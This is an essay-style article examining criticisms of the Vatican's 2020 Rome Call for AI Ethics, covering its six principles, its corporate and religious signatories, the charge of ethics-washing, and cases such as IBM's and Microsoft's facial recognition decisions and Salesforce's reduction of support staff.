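# Criticisms of the Rome Call for AI Ethics and of the Vatican's partnership with technology companies

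## The Rome Call, its signatories and Renzo Pegoraro

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a statement of six principles for artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's body for bioethics, launched it in Rome on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government. Universities, leaders of other religions and three more large technology companies have signed since. Much of the criticism begins with the text, which is short and easy to agree with. Critics doubt that signing it changes what a company does, and some doubt that the Vatican should sign statements with companies at all. Renzo Pegoraro, a physician and bioethicist, became responsible for defending the Call when he was made president of the Academy in May 2025.

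### How a bioethics academy came to write about AI

Pope John Paul II founded the Academy in 1994 to study questions of medicine and law that bear on human life. The pope chooses its members. Its traditional subjects are abortion, prenatal diagnosis, euthanasia, palliative care and stem cells, which have little to do with software. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president in 2020, explained its turn to technology three days before the signing, in remarks published in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). He said Pope Francis had asked the Academy to widen its idea of human life and to think about new technologies, so it took up robotics in 2019 and AI in 2020. He gave another reason almost as an aside, saying that "those directly concerned" had solicited the Academy's interest or, if one preferred, invited it.

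Paglia did not say who they were. The Vatican had hosted talks on AI with scientists and technology executives as early as 2016, according to Catholic News Agency. McCormick (2020), in *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that IBM and Microsoft, which both went on to sign the document, had hosted representatives of the Academy and given it feedback during the drafting. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had met Pope Francis in 2019. McCormick gives no detail of the feedback, which may have been slight, so it is unclear how far it shaped the wording.

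John Kelly III, the IBM executive vice president who signed the Call, told McCormick that he knew of no earlier case of the Vatican issuing guidelines on a technology and inviting a big technology company to sign them. Kelly thus described the Vatican as doing the inviting, whereas Paglia said the people concerned did. Both accounts may be right if the companies raised the subject and the Academy then asked them to sign.

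Paglia told the press conference that the Rome Call was "not an official text of the Academy" but a document of shared commitments that the Academy proposed. He said the Academy was not entering into exclusive industrial partnerships or sponsoring anything.

Five people signed the Call on 28 February: Paglia, Smith, Kelly, Italy's innovation minister Paola Pisano, and Qu Dongyu, who signed for the FAO as its director-general. David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, gave an address but did not sign. Paglia read out a speech that Pope Francis had prepared. The RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican non-profit that promotes the Call, now has that day's press release online as *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). In it, Paglia called the first signing "a starting point" and said that joining affected a company's costs and how it develops and distributes its products.

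### Three parts and six principles

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is only a few pages long. It has an introduction and three parts, on ethics, education and rights.

The ethics section of the Rome Call opens with Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on the equal dignity of all human beings. It then sets three requirements for technology to count as progress: the technology must include everyone and discriminate against no one, serve the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. It also says that people must know when they are dealing with a machine, and that nobody may use AI to exploit people, especially the vulnerable.

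On education, the Rome Call proposes curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology. It also proposes lifelong learning for the elderly, who should still have access to offline services during the digital transition, and AI tools that help people with disabilities learn and become more independent. Very little of this is addressed to technology companies in particular, and schools and governments would have to do most of it.

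The Rome Call comes closest to law in its section on rights, which describes values, principles and "in some cases, legal regulations" as indispensable. It calls for new forms of regulation for technologies that carry a higher risk to human rights, and its only example is facial recognition. It also says it is essential to consider a "duty of explanation", under which a person could learn an algorithm's purpose and the logic behind its decision.

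This part ends with the six principles, which are introduced by a mild sentence: "the sponsors of the call express their desire to work together" to promote "algor-ethics". The word, which the Academy also writes "algorethics", means building ethical principles into AI systems from the design stage. At the press conference, Father Paolo Benanti, the theologian most closely associated with the idea, described a more technical aim. He wanted a way to "make good and bad evaluations computable", with ethical norms in a language that machines can use. The Call contains nothing of that kind, and its principles are written in ordinary prose for people to apply.

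The RenAIssance Foundation has since reworded them on its web page *The call*, and the two versions differ more than a reader might expect.

| Principle | Text of 28 February 2020 | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | "AI systems must be understandable to all" |
| Inclusion | "the needs of all human beings must be taken into consideration"; the aim is that everyone benefits and has "the best possible conditions to express themselves and develop" | AI systems "must not discriminate against anyone", because all have equal dignity |
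| Responsibility | those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency" | under the new name "Accountability": someone must always take "responsibility for what a machine does" |
| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias", in order to protect fairness and human dignity | AI systems "must not follow or create biases" |
| Reliability | "AI systems must be able to work reliably" | "AI must be reliable" |
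| Security and privacy | systems must "work securely and respect the privacy of users" | the same in substance |

The website's version is stricter in places. It drops the words "in principle" from the first principle, and its third principle requires that somebody answer for each machine. Neither version, however, provides for full accountability, which would require arrangements such as audits, complaints and remedies that make an organisation answer for its conduct. On the website, signatories also "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, a much stronger commitment than the desire to work together expressed in the 2020 wording, which is what Microsoft and IBM signed.

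### Who has signed since 2020

Any organisation can sign the Rome Call, including companies, governments, universities and religious bodies, and individuals can add their names as endorsers. On 26 and 27 October 2022, the Academy held a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, where eight universities signed. IBM, one of the first corporate signatories, co-organised the summit with Notre Dame and so helped to recruit later signatories. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024) lists the eight as Notre Dame, Florida, Navarra, Johannesburg, Chuo in Tokyo, SWPS in Warsaw, Schiller International in Madrid and the Catholic University of Croatia. Deans of Latin American universities signed on 21 September 2023, at a meeting with Pope Francis.

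Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, signed with Paglia and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah. The sheikh represented Abdallah bin Bayyah, head of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. Smith attended for Microsoft and Dario Gil for IBM.

Cisco, which builds computer networks, was the next large company to sign. Its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed in Rome on 24 April 2024 after an audience with the Pope, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). On 10 July, Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian, Bahá'í and other leaders signed in the Peace Memorial Park in Hiroshima, at an event attended by representatives of the Japanese government, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco (Holy See Press Office, 2024). The foundation counted eleven religions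 and sixteen new signatories at the event, which also produced an addendum on generative AI.

Two more companies signed in 2025. The chip designer Qualcomm signed on 13 June, when its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, came to the Academy (RenAIssance Foundation, *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025). Sabastian Niles, president and chief legal officer of the business software company Salesforce, signed on 27 October. Pegoraro welcomed Salesforce's signature as a step from abstract principles to practice (RenAIssance Foundation, *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025).

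The RenAIssance Foundation's news list, as of 5 December 2026, includes no company signing after Salesforce. The newer items concern academic events and agreements with other institutions, including the UN-backed University for Peace and, on 16 November 2026, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. Small organisations have continued to join. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the foundation added a girls' school in Dallas, an online learning institute, an Islamic association and an institute for global justice.

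Fortune (2020) noted on the day of the first signing that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed, though they might do so later. All three belonged to the Partnership on AI, an organisation with its own ethical principles, as did Microsoft and IBM, the Call's first corporate signatories. Some critics had already accused the Partnership of using its influence to weaken government regulation. That complaint is similar to one of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control.

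Almost seven years later, the foundation has not announced signatures from Amazon, Meta, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, the last three of which make the most capable publicly available AI models. It held a ceremony for each of Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce when they signed, so it would probably have announced these companies too. When Benanti introduced the Call in 2020, he could fairly describe IBM and Microsoft as two of the major manufacturers of AI. The companies that have joined them since sell networks, chips and business software.

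A company can evidently get the Pope's attention and speak at a Vatican event without signing the Rome Call. Anthropic has not signed it, but its co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, his encyclical (a papal teaching letter) on AI. Anthropic published the speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026).

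### The foundation, and the men who speak for the Call

Pope Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021, on Paglia's proposal. It is based at the Academy and is legally an instrument of it. The foundation says on its "about" page that its jobs are to encourage ethical reflection on new technologies, to spread the Rome Call by working with governments, universities and companies that develop AI, and to raise money for this work. It also has a small study centre, whose first paper, in April 2023, was on the use of AI in managing migration.

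According to its *Join Us* page, the RenAIssance Foundation requires organisations that sign the Call to make "concrete commitments" to apply its principles, pledge to promote them and bring in partners, and commit to reporting on what they have done. It also says it is looking for organisations whose policies and actions are not incompatible with the Call. In return, it offers membership of a network and a mention on its website.

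Three clergymen have done most of the public speaking for the Call. Paglia launched it as president of the Academy, signed it first and also presided over the foundation. He retired in May 2025, at 80, but spoke for the Academy as president emeritus at the Qualcomm signing a few weeks later. Benanti, a Franciscan friar born in Rome in 1973, teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University. As the foundation's scientific director, he is responsible more for the ideas behind the Call than for its administration. He has advised both Pope Francis and Pope Leo on AI, and in October 2023 the UN secretary-general appointed him to an advisory body on the subject.

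Pegoraro came to AI from medicine. He took a medical degree at Padua, then degrees in moral theology and bioethics, and taught nursing ethics at the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome, according to *Renzo Pegoraro*, a profile by Georgetown University's Berkley Center. He was president of the European Association of Centres of Medical Ethics from 2010 to 2013. He became chancellor of the Academy in 2011 and was one of its senior officers when it drafted the Call, though Paglia signed it. Pope Leo promoted him to president on 27 May 2025, according to Aleteia's *Msgr. Renzo Pegoraro, new president of Pontifical Academy for Life*. He now heads the foundation as well. He seldom replies to critics by name. Before his presidency, most replies came from Paglia and Benanti, and many of Pegoraro's own have to be inferred from his general statements about AI.

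Critics make three objections to the Rome Call. They say it is vague and non-binding, meaning it creates no legal duty and carries no penalty for breach. They say it can be used for ethics-washing, in which a company uses ethical statements to gain a good reputation or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. They also say the Church should not lend its moral authority to large technology companies.

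## The objection that the Rome Call is vague and non-binding

People who call the Rome Call toothless usually object either that its principles are too general to guide engineers or that a company faces no penalty for signing the Call and then ignoring it. These complaints are separate, because a vague rule can be binding, like the "reasonable care" standard that courts enforce, and a detailed technical standard can be voluntary. More precise drafting would fix the vagueness but would not add a penalty.

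### Whether the principles can guide anyone

The most detailed criticism of the Call's wording comes from *AI and Ethics*, an article by AI and Faith, a group that brings religious ethics into debates about AI. The article has no byline, though its author writes as research director of the group's think tank. It is also undated, but it mentions only signatories from 2020, so it probably dates from the Call's early years. *AI and Ethics* sorts the contents of ethical statements from more than 30 other organisations into over 40 categories of principle and checks the Call against them. It finds nothing in the Call that conflicts with the other statements, but the Call is one of the briefest and least explained, and its list of principles omits many of the categories, including employment, liability and propaganda.

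This count proves little by itself, since any list of six will miss most of 40 categories. The author also complains that the Call has no precept against harming people, which seems harsh because the Call requires AI systems to "serve and protect human beings".

The line-by-line criticism is stronger. The reliability principle, that AI systems "must be able to work reliably", is circular. The author asks whether it means that a system works well, does not crash, gives consistent results or causes no accidental harm. Each would need a different test. The Call does not define "explainable" either. A chart of the inputs that most influence a model may satisfy the engineer who built it but mean nothing to a customer whose application it rejected, and the Call does not specify which of them the explanation is for. One principle treats "transparency" as a property of AI systems and another treats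 it as a duty of the people who build them, without indicating what those people should be open about.

The author, who writes from the Jewish tradition, compares the principles to commandments. The Torah forbids work on the Sabbath but hardly defines work, and only the Mishnah, the later written code of Jewish oral law, set out 39 categories of it. The comparison is more favorable to the Call than it looks, because a short rule can work well if somebody keeps interpreting it and writes the interpretations down. The author complains that nobody had yet done this for the Call.

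*The Rome Call to Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a paper for a conference at Leeds Trinity University in June 2022, focuses on the words "in principle" in the transparency principle. According to its abstract, a better document would have called for an end to "black boxes" and other unexplainable AI. That demand would have been clear, but it would also have ruled out much of modern machine learning, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its outputs. It is hard to imagine Microsoft or IBM signing such a document, so some of the vagueness was probably necessary to get the signatures.

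AI and Faith's most serious charge is that the Call has no accountability clause. The author contrasts this with the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which cover audits, reporting of negative impacts, and redress for people a system has treated unjustly.

In a 2023 article in a Mexican bioethics journal, *Rome call for AI Ethics: the birth of a movement*, Pegoraro and Elisabetta Curzel, of the RenAIssance Foundation's press office, name the third principle "Accountability" instead of "Responsibility", as the foundation's website does. The change may be no more than a translator's choice, since the Italian word *responsabilità* covers both. The renamed principle requires people who design and implement AI to do so "based on accountability and transparency", which is as circular as the reliability principle and still leaves open who answers to whom. IBM also uses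 "accountability", and adds that its own Principles for Trust and Transparency already propose all six of the Call's principles. If so, the Call's principles required little of IBM that it had not already promised.

### What a signatory undertakes to do

The Pontifical Academy for Life's official text of the Rome Call often uses "must", but the subject is usually AI systems, education, or nobody in particular. The sponsors express only a desire to work together.

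The passages on law are similar. The Rome Call advocates new regulation of technologies such as facial recognition, but does not say who should bring it about or what the rules should contain. It makes it essential only to consider a duty of explanation, so a company can consider one, decide against it and still comply.

The Rome Call has no audits, route for complaints, reporting requirement or procedure for expelling signatories. The RenAIssance Foundation does ask signatories to commit to reporting, but only on their initiatives, which a company would gladly publicise anyway. Under its joining conditions, signatories do not have to report failures, nobody is named to check the reports, and there is no penalty for not filing one. The conditions also do not cover signatories that adopt policies incompatible with the Call after joining.

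Like the website, a brochure from the Pontifical Academy for Life and its foundation makes the commitment sound larger than it is in the official text. In the brochure, the signatories "committed to request" an AI that serves everyone and does not have greater profit as its sole goal. Pegoraro and Curzel write that signatories "pledge to demand" it. The official text contains no such promise about profit. A university or a government can sensibly demand good AI, but it is strange for Microsoft to do so, since it builds AI itself.

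### A refused loan

In a podcast described in the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics on Tech on Earth*, Benanti argued that a machine with the power to refuse someone a loan must take in human ethical values as well as execute code. Suppose a bank that has signed the Call turns down an applicant because of a score from an AI system it bought from another signatory.

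Under the transparency principle, the system should "in principle" be explainable. The section on rights comes closer to what she wants, with the statement that systems "must be able to offer individuals information on the logic behind the algorithms". But that statement is from the passage that calls it essential to *consider* the duty, so she cannot hold the bank to it.

The Call's impartiality principle rules out bias, but a credit model is meant to treat applicants differently, so a lender using one needs to know which differences count as bias. The Call's section on ethics borrows a list from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that includes race, sex, religion and "property". Read literally, the list would bar a lender from counting a lack of assets against an applicant. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, but the Call appoints nobody to interpret the text.

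The responsibility principle covers both those who design a system and those who deploy it, so the bank and its supplier can each refer her to the other. The privacy principle protects her data from misuse but doesn't give her a way to correct it. She can write to either company or to the foundation, but the Call doesn't require any of them to reply.

An applicant in the European Union can do much more under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Where a lender may use such a system because a contract requires it or the applicant has consented, she has the right to give her view, contest the result and have a person review her case.

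The EU's Court of Justice has since made these rights more definite. In 2023, it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, so a company that produces scores cannot always claim that the bank made the decision. In February 2025, it ruled that an Austrian customer who was refused a contract by a mobile phone company had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that providing a mathematical formula would not be enough.

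National laws under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, go further for most consumer loans. They cover assessments that are only partly automated, and they let the applicant ask for an explanation and a review. The EU's AI Act also classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Even without those duties, if the bank ignores the applicant's rights over her data, she can complain to a public authority, go to court and claim damages. The authority can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

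Laws that entitle a rejected loan applicant to an explanation do not guarantee her the loan, but they do give her somebody to ask. The bank may explain its decision and refuse her again, and a company may claim trade secrets, in which case an authority or a court decides how much she sees. The Rome Call would matter most to an applicant in a country without such laws, where she would have only the Call to rely on.

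### "A starting point" and "a cultural movement"

Several replies to these criticisms predate them. The Call's own introduction describes it as "a step forward" in the search for "a language and solutions we can share", and the AI and Faith article credits it for this modesty. Paglia called the first signing a starting point on the day it took place, not in response to a critic. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's release, he hoped for a movement that would draw in public institutions, NGOs and industries, and described the text as "a first attempt to formulate a set of ethical criteria" with common reference points. Mind Matters (2020), an American website on natural and artificial intelligence, paraphrased this language as "bringing together even more VIPs to talk about AI".

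The joke is a bit unfair. The Universal Declaration, which the Call quotes, was also non-binding when the UN adopted it in 1948, and the two covenants that bind states followed only in 1966. A defender of the Call could reasonably ask for the same patience. But the UN planned a binding covenant from the start, whereas the Call's sponsors promised none. The Commission's expert group had also published its guidelines in April 2019, ten months before the Call, so the Call was not a first attempt in any broad sense, and its drafters could have consulted a model with a redress clause. Paglia may have meant a first attempt shared by a church, companies and governments, which is easier to defend.

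Pegoraro's answer has to be inferred from the 2023 article, a general account of the Call that names no critics. He and Curzel describe the Call as "first and foremost a cultural movement that aims to bring about change". They present algorethics "not as an instrument of restraint but to provide direction and guidance". On this view, the absence of penalties is not a defect, because the Call was never meant to restrain anyone. This answer is coherent, but if the Call does not restrain its signatories, a signature is poor evidence of how a company behaves.

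A movement should also be able to show what it has changed. Pegoraro and Curzel write that "many companies have tried to make this vision their own", but give no example of a changed product. They report the Call's "dissemination" in organisations such as Oracle, Facebook and MIT, but dissemination falls short of adoption. They also cite Stanford University's 2021 *AI Index Report*, which ranked the Call among the previous year's top five topics in AI ethics. They count this as "media impact", and it is good evidence of publicity, but it doesn't show that companies changed their products.

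Elsewhere in the article, Pegoraro and Curzel say that AI needs specific regulation to protect people's right to know what happens to their data. They also quote a scholar on the right to challenge an automated decision before a human expert, which the loan applicant lacks under the Call. They describe how DeepMind Health obtained the records of 1.6 million patients without telling them. The company set up an ethics committee after the scandal, but then Google took it over fully and, in their words, "the issue was put aside". This example strongly supports the case against relying on voluntary ethics.

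Three kinds of partner share the work. Institutions such as the Academy supply values, technology companies implement solutions, and political partners "regulate the limits of use". Pegoraro can therefore say that enforcement was always the job of governments. The article does not cover what should happen until governments act, or where they do nothing.

### Whether education supplies the detail

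Education is the most practical reply to the objection, because people with the right training might turn a vague principle into a sensible decision. Pegoraro and Curzel write that universities recognised a gap in their teaching and "decided both to join the call and develop curricula". According to the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 36 universities sent representatives to a summit in October 2022, and eight of them signed the Call. In a brainstorming session, participants suggested a shared catalogue of courses and a joint appeal to accrediting bodies to make AI ethics part of required curricula, but the lab's account mentions no decision to carry out either idea. Individual universities may well have added courses since, but the summit alone does not show that the Call was the reason.

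In a July 2025 interview, *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*, Catholic News Service asked Pegoraro a friendly question about how the Academy would build on the Call, especially in medicine. He pointed to a conference on AI and medicine, which the Academy was organising in Rome for 10 to 12 November with an international federation of Catholic doctors, and described it as a way to "enhance" the Call. Medicine is a good place to begin because its existing licensing bodies and complaints procedures could give the principles some force. A conference can prepare for that, but it does not bind a hospital or a supplier. Asked later about the most urgent issues, Pegoraro said that EU and UN efforts on data protection were "not enough" and called for a global debate.

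Commitments to educate suit some signatories. A working group of the Canadian Council of Churches, which had already helped host an international webinar, joined the Rome Call in October 2024. It promised to continue its theological reflection, teach its member churches and try to recruit others. A church group that builds no AI can fully keep such promises, but so could a company that sells AI, without changing any of its products.

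### The Hiroshima addendum

The 2024 addendum on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) comes closest to the written interpretation that AI and Faith's author wanted. Before the event in Hiroshima, Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) announced that the addendum would become "an integral part" of the Call. The full text, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, applies each of the Call's six principles to generative AI.

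The addendum is a real improvement on transparency. It requires that whatever a machine generates "must be immediately recognizable to each user", which a tester could check by showing people samples. Under its accountability heading, the addendum calls for standards to certify where digital content comes from and for a reliable way to trace its history. This is also fairly specific, but it concerns the origin of a picture or video and does not make a company answer for its conduct. The wording on reliability has hardly improved, since it calls for "special attention to the reliability and robustness of these systems" when they are generative.

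The addendum addresses part of the complaint about vagueness, for one kind of AI. It provides no enforcement or remedy, and it does not help the loan applicant because it does not cover credit scores. In a contract, it would be a serious question whether Microsoft and IBM, which signed in 2020, had accepted the additions. The Call has no procedure for amendment, so it is unclear whether they have.

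### Pope Leo's call for institutions

Pope Leo XIV came close to making the objection himself on 30 October 2026, when he spoke at the Vatican to a meeting that the Academy had organised with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) reports that he said "we already know many of the ethical principles" for AI, and that the world now needs "institutions capable of putting these principles into practice", particularly international ones.

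The Associated Press, in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), quotes the pope as saying that such a framework requires "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". He says people should be able to examine decisions about AI, challenge them when necessary and obtain remedies for harm. The headline is slightly firmer than the speech, because in the Vatican's Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he calls this *perhaps* the most urgent challenge. The Italian also uses *responsabilità* where the English uses "accountability", so translation is the more likely reason that the name of the Rome Call's third principle varies.

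Leo's speech conceded that the Call's principles are not enough, which its drafters had never quite denied, and left the job of enforcing them to others. He told the body that launched the Call that people recognise the right direction but are not doing enough to move forward, and Pegoraro had said that algorethics would provide direction. The things Leo asked for are also missing from the Call. But he was talking about the governance of AI in general, and he looked mainly to international institutions for oversight. That fits the Call's own appeal for regulation and Pegoraro's division of labour, in which political partners set the limits. The Vatican has no power to inspect a company's software or compensate its customers.

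A voluntary scheme can discipline its members without a state's powers, so the Academy still has to explain why the Rome Call does not. The UN Global Compact, a pledge on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption that companies have signed since 2000, requires regular progress reports and has removed thousands of companies for failing to file them. This is a low standard, since the Compact does little to check whether the reports are true. The RenAIssance Foundation could meet it without a new institution, because it already asks signatories to commit to reporting.

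## The charge of ethics-washing

The Rome Call commits companies to so little that critics suspect them of having other reasons to sign. Critics who call this ethics-washing argue that signing brings a company moral credit, which is worth more than usual because it comes from the Vatican. This credit makes the public and legislators less keen on regulation, and the company carries on as before. The argument doesn't depend on the effect on regulation, because a good reputation is worth having anyway. But it does depend on the company's conduct, since a company that wins praise easily and then behaves well has not deceived anybody.

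### What the first critics said

The clearest early statement of the charge is The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020), published three days after the signing. The writer points out that many technology companies, including Microsoft, already had similar principles. The writer thinks the Call's vagueness about regulation reflects a growing belief among large companies that new rules are inevitable but that they can still shape them. Without legal enforcement, the writer argues, trusting the companies to follow the principles "would be an act of blind faith".

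Even this article makes the charge less directly than it first appears to. The term "ethics-washing" appears in a subheading phrased as a question, and the accusations beneath it concern Silicon Valley's ethics guidelines in general. The only conduct the writer discusses is Microsoft's reliance on an internal ethics committee that predates the Call, which the writer gives as an example of poor transparency.

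*Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI*, published by Axios on the day of the signing, quotes Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, who wanted binding and detailed policies for technology companies. She was talking about the industry as a whole. The article also uses a line about "a trap of ethics-washing" that Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review wrote in 2019, before the Call existed.

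Kahn's (2020) report for Fortune, *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, likewise describes campaigners' complaints that earlier ethical codes avoided outright bans, for example on autonomous weapons. Kahn predicted that the Call might meet similar criticism. Most of his own remarks about the Call concern its vague wording, but he also noted that neither Microsoft nor IBM, both signatories, had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services. Microsoft had recently won a Pentagon cloud contract that was to include AI for war fighting, and Kahn thought some of that work "might not sit easily" with the Vatican's principles. Neither of the other two articles came as close to describing a conflict between the Call and a signatory's business.

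### What a signature costs

Paglia disagreed that signing required little of signatories. In remarks from the launch, published on Rome Call's *Speeches* page, he said that endorsing the Call entails "a relevant engagement in terms of costs and industrial commitment", but he gave no figure or example. "Relevant" is probably a literal translation of the Italian *rilevante*, which means considerable.

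Whether he was right depends on what the companies would have spent anyway. IBM has an AI ethics board that oversees its internal processes and risk assessments, which must cost something. But IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*, written after the 2024 Hiroshima event, traces this work to principles IBM introduced in 2018. When Cisco signed, Paglia himself spoke of the company's "already present corporate commitment", according to the RenAIssance Foundation. Signing therefore probably added little to these companies' costs.

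Paglia left out one drawback of signing, which is that it gives critics a text to quote against the company. Nobody would have much reason to compare Salesforce's staffing with a Vatican document if Salesforce had not signed it.

### What a company gains

The evidence that the companies gained moral credit is much stronger. Two weeks before the launch, the Pontifical Academy for Life (2020) prepared a supplement, marked as advertising, for the newspaper La Repubblica. It announced a document asking technology companies for an ethical commitment and presented Microsoft and IBM as having taken up the challenge. It also directed readers to a photograph of Smith meeting Pope Francis. Smith used the credit too, telling McCormick that the signature "affirms our commitment" to developing AI with a clear focus on ethics.

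It is harder to tell whether Microsoft wanted credit. In an interview that Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2024) published in Portuguese, Paglia recalled that Smith came to see him in 2019 to find out whether the Church could support his work on new technologies, which sounds like a request for an endorsement. But Paglia also remembered Smith telling him that Microsoft had about 50,000 engineers at its headquarters and that none of them had a clear idea where the machine's action should end and the human's begin. In Paglia's account, the company was looking for a discussion of ethics. Paglia was recalling, five years later, a meeting that led to his own project, and Smith may well have wanted both an endorsement and a discussion.

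### Whether the credit holds off regulation

The Call encourages new regulation, which weakens the charge that companies use it as an argument against legislation. Its supporters later went further. At the interfaith signing in January 2023, the experts, academics and religious leaders present agreed on a statement that "voluntary regulation is insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress", according to USCCB's *North Star* (2023), a Catholic News Service report on the US bishops' website. Smith and Dario Gil of IBM spoke at the same event.

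Critics answer that companies may welcome regulation if they can help write it. The Next Web cites Mark Zuckerberg, who called for more regulation of large technology companies and offered his own suggestions while the EU was preparing rules and American lawmakers were threatening to break up Facebook. David Cicilline, a US congressman, replied that Zuckerberg "doesn't get to make the rules anymore".

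Zuckerberg's company had not signed the Call, but Microsoft, which had, partly fits the same pattern. By June 2020 Smith had been urging lawmakers to act on facial recognition for two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). A bill in Washington, Microsoft's home state, borrowed heavily from his proposals and failed twice. Microsoft did want regulation, but activists wanted stricter laws, including outright bans.

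This shows lobbying that began before the Call. To show that the Call helped, critics would need evidence such as a lobbyist citing it to legislators or a legislator softening a bill because of it. None of the three early articles offers any. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the Call did not stop regulation there, though it may have had some smaller effect on what the rules contain.

### Facial recognition in June 2020

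The best candidate for a change in conduct involves facial recognition, which the Rome Call had singled out. On 8 June 2020, a little over three months after IBM and Microsoft signed the Call, IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 11 June, Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

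IBM's stated reasons for pulling out of facial recognition suggest influences other than the Rome Call. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* (Bernoff) reproduces the company's announcement, which presents the decision as part of a letter on "Racial Justice Reform". The letter came amid the protests over the deaths of George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, and it went to five Democratic members of Congress, according to CRN's *Arvind Krishna*. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) quotes Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, as opposing any use of the technology that conflicted with the company's "principles of trust and transparency", which date from 2018.

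In Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*, Smith also cites his company's own principles as the reason it was not selling facial recognition to US police departments at the time. Microsoft therefore lost no existing police customers in the United States by making the promise. It had been asking for federal legislation since 2018, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020), and Kahn had reported its reservations about the technology on the day it signed the Call.

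Unlike IBM and Microsoft, Amazon had not signed the Call. It still stopped police use of its facial recognition the same week they acted, as *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) reported. The protests put pressure on all three companies and explain the timing much better than the Call does. The two signatories did go further, since Amazon's pause was for one year, while Microsoft's had no end date and IBM left the market. But three companies are too few to show that signing made the difference.

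Smith and Gil both supplied statements for Rome Call's *Building momentum on the ethical approach towards Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on the Call's first anniversary. Smith wrote that the Call helped to promote "a thoughtful, respectful and inclusive conversation", and Gil listed IBM's governance framework, training and software tools. Neither mentioned facial recognition, though the anniversary was an obvious time to do so if the Call had contributed to their companies' decisions. The omission is not conclusive, since the talks with the Academy may have influenced people at either company in ways that nobody recorded, but no public evidence links the decisions to the Call. The decisions do count against the broadest form of the charge, since IBM, at least, gave up a product on ethical grounds after signing.

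### Salesforce and its support staff

Salesforce is a stronger example for critics. About eight weeks before the company signed the Rome Call, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut his customer support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". By then, AI agents (programs that handle customer requests with little or no human help) were handling about as many conversations as human staff, with nearly identical satisfaction scores, according to Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*.

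Benioff's figures do not mean that Salesforce dismissed 4,000 people. A spokesperson told reporters that the company no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles" and had moved hundreds of employees to other work, according to KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says*. Salesforce (2026) later wrote that the team had shrunk "through attrition and redeployment" while the company hired thousands of people elsewhere. Mitchell also reports that a former employee called Benioff's account a lie and said the AI was not ready, so Benioff may have exaggerated how much of the work it had taken over. It is therefore unclear how many people lost their jobs because of AI.

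The introduction to the Call envisions human beings "supported rather than gradually replaced" by technology. Salesforce's defence describes the gradual replacement that this vision rejects. A company that leaves support jobs empty when people quit, because software now does the work, is gradually replacing people even if it never dismisses anyone.

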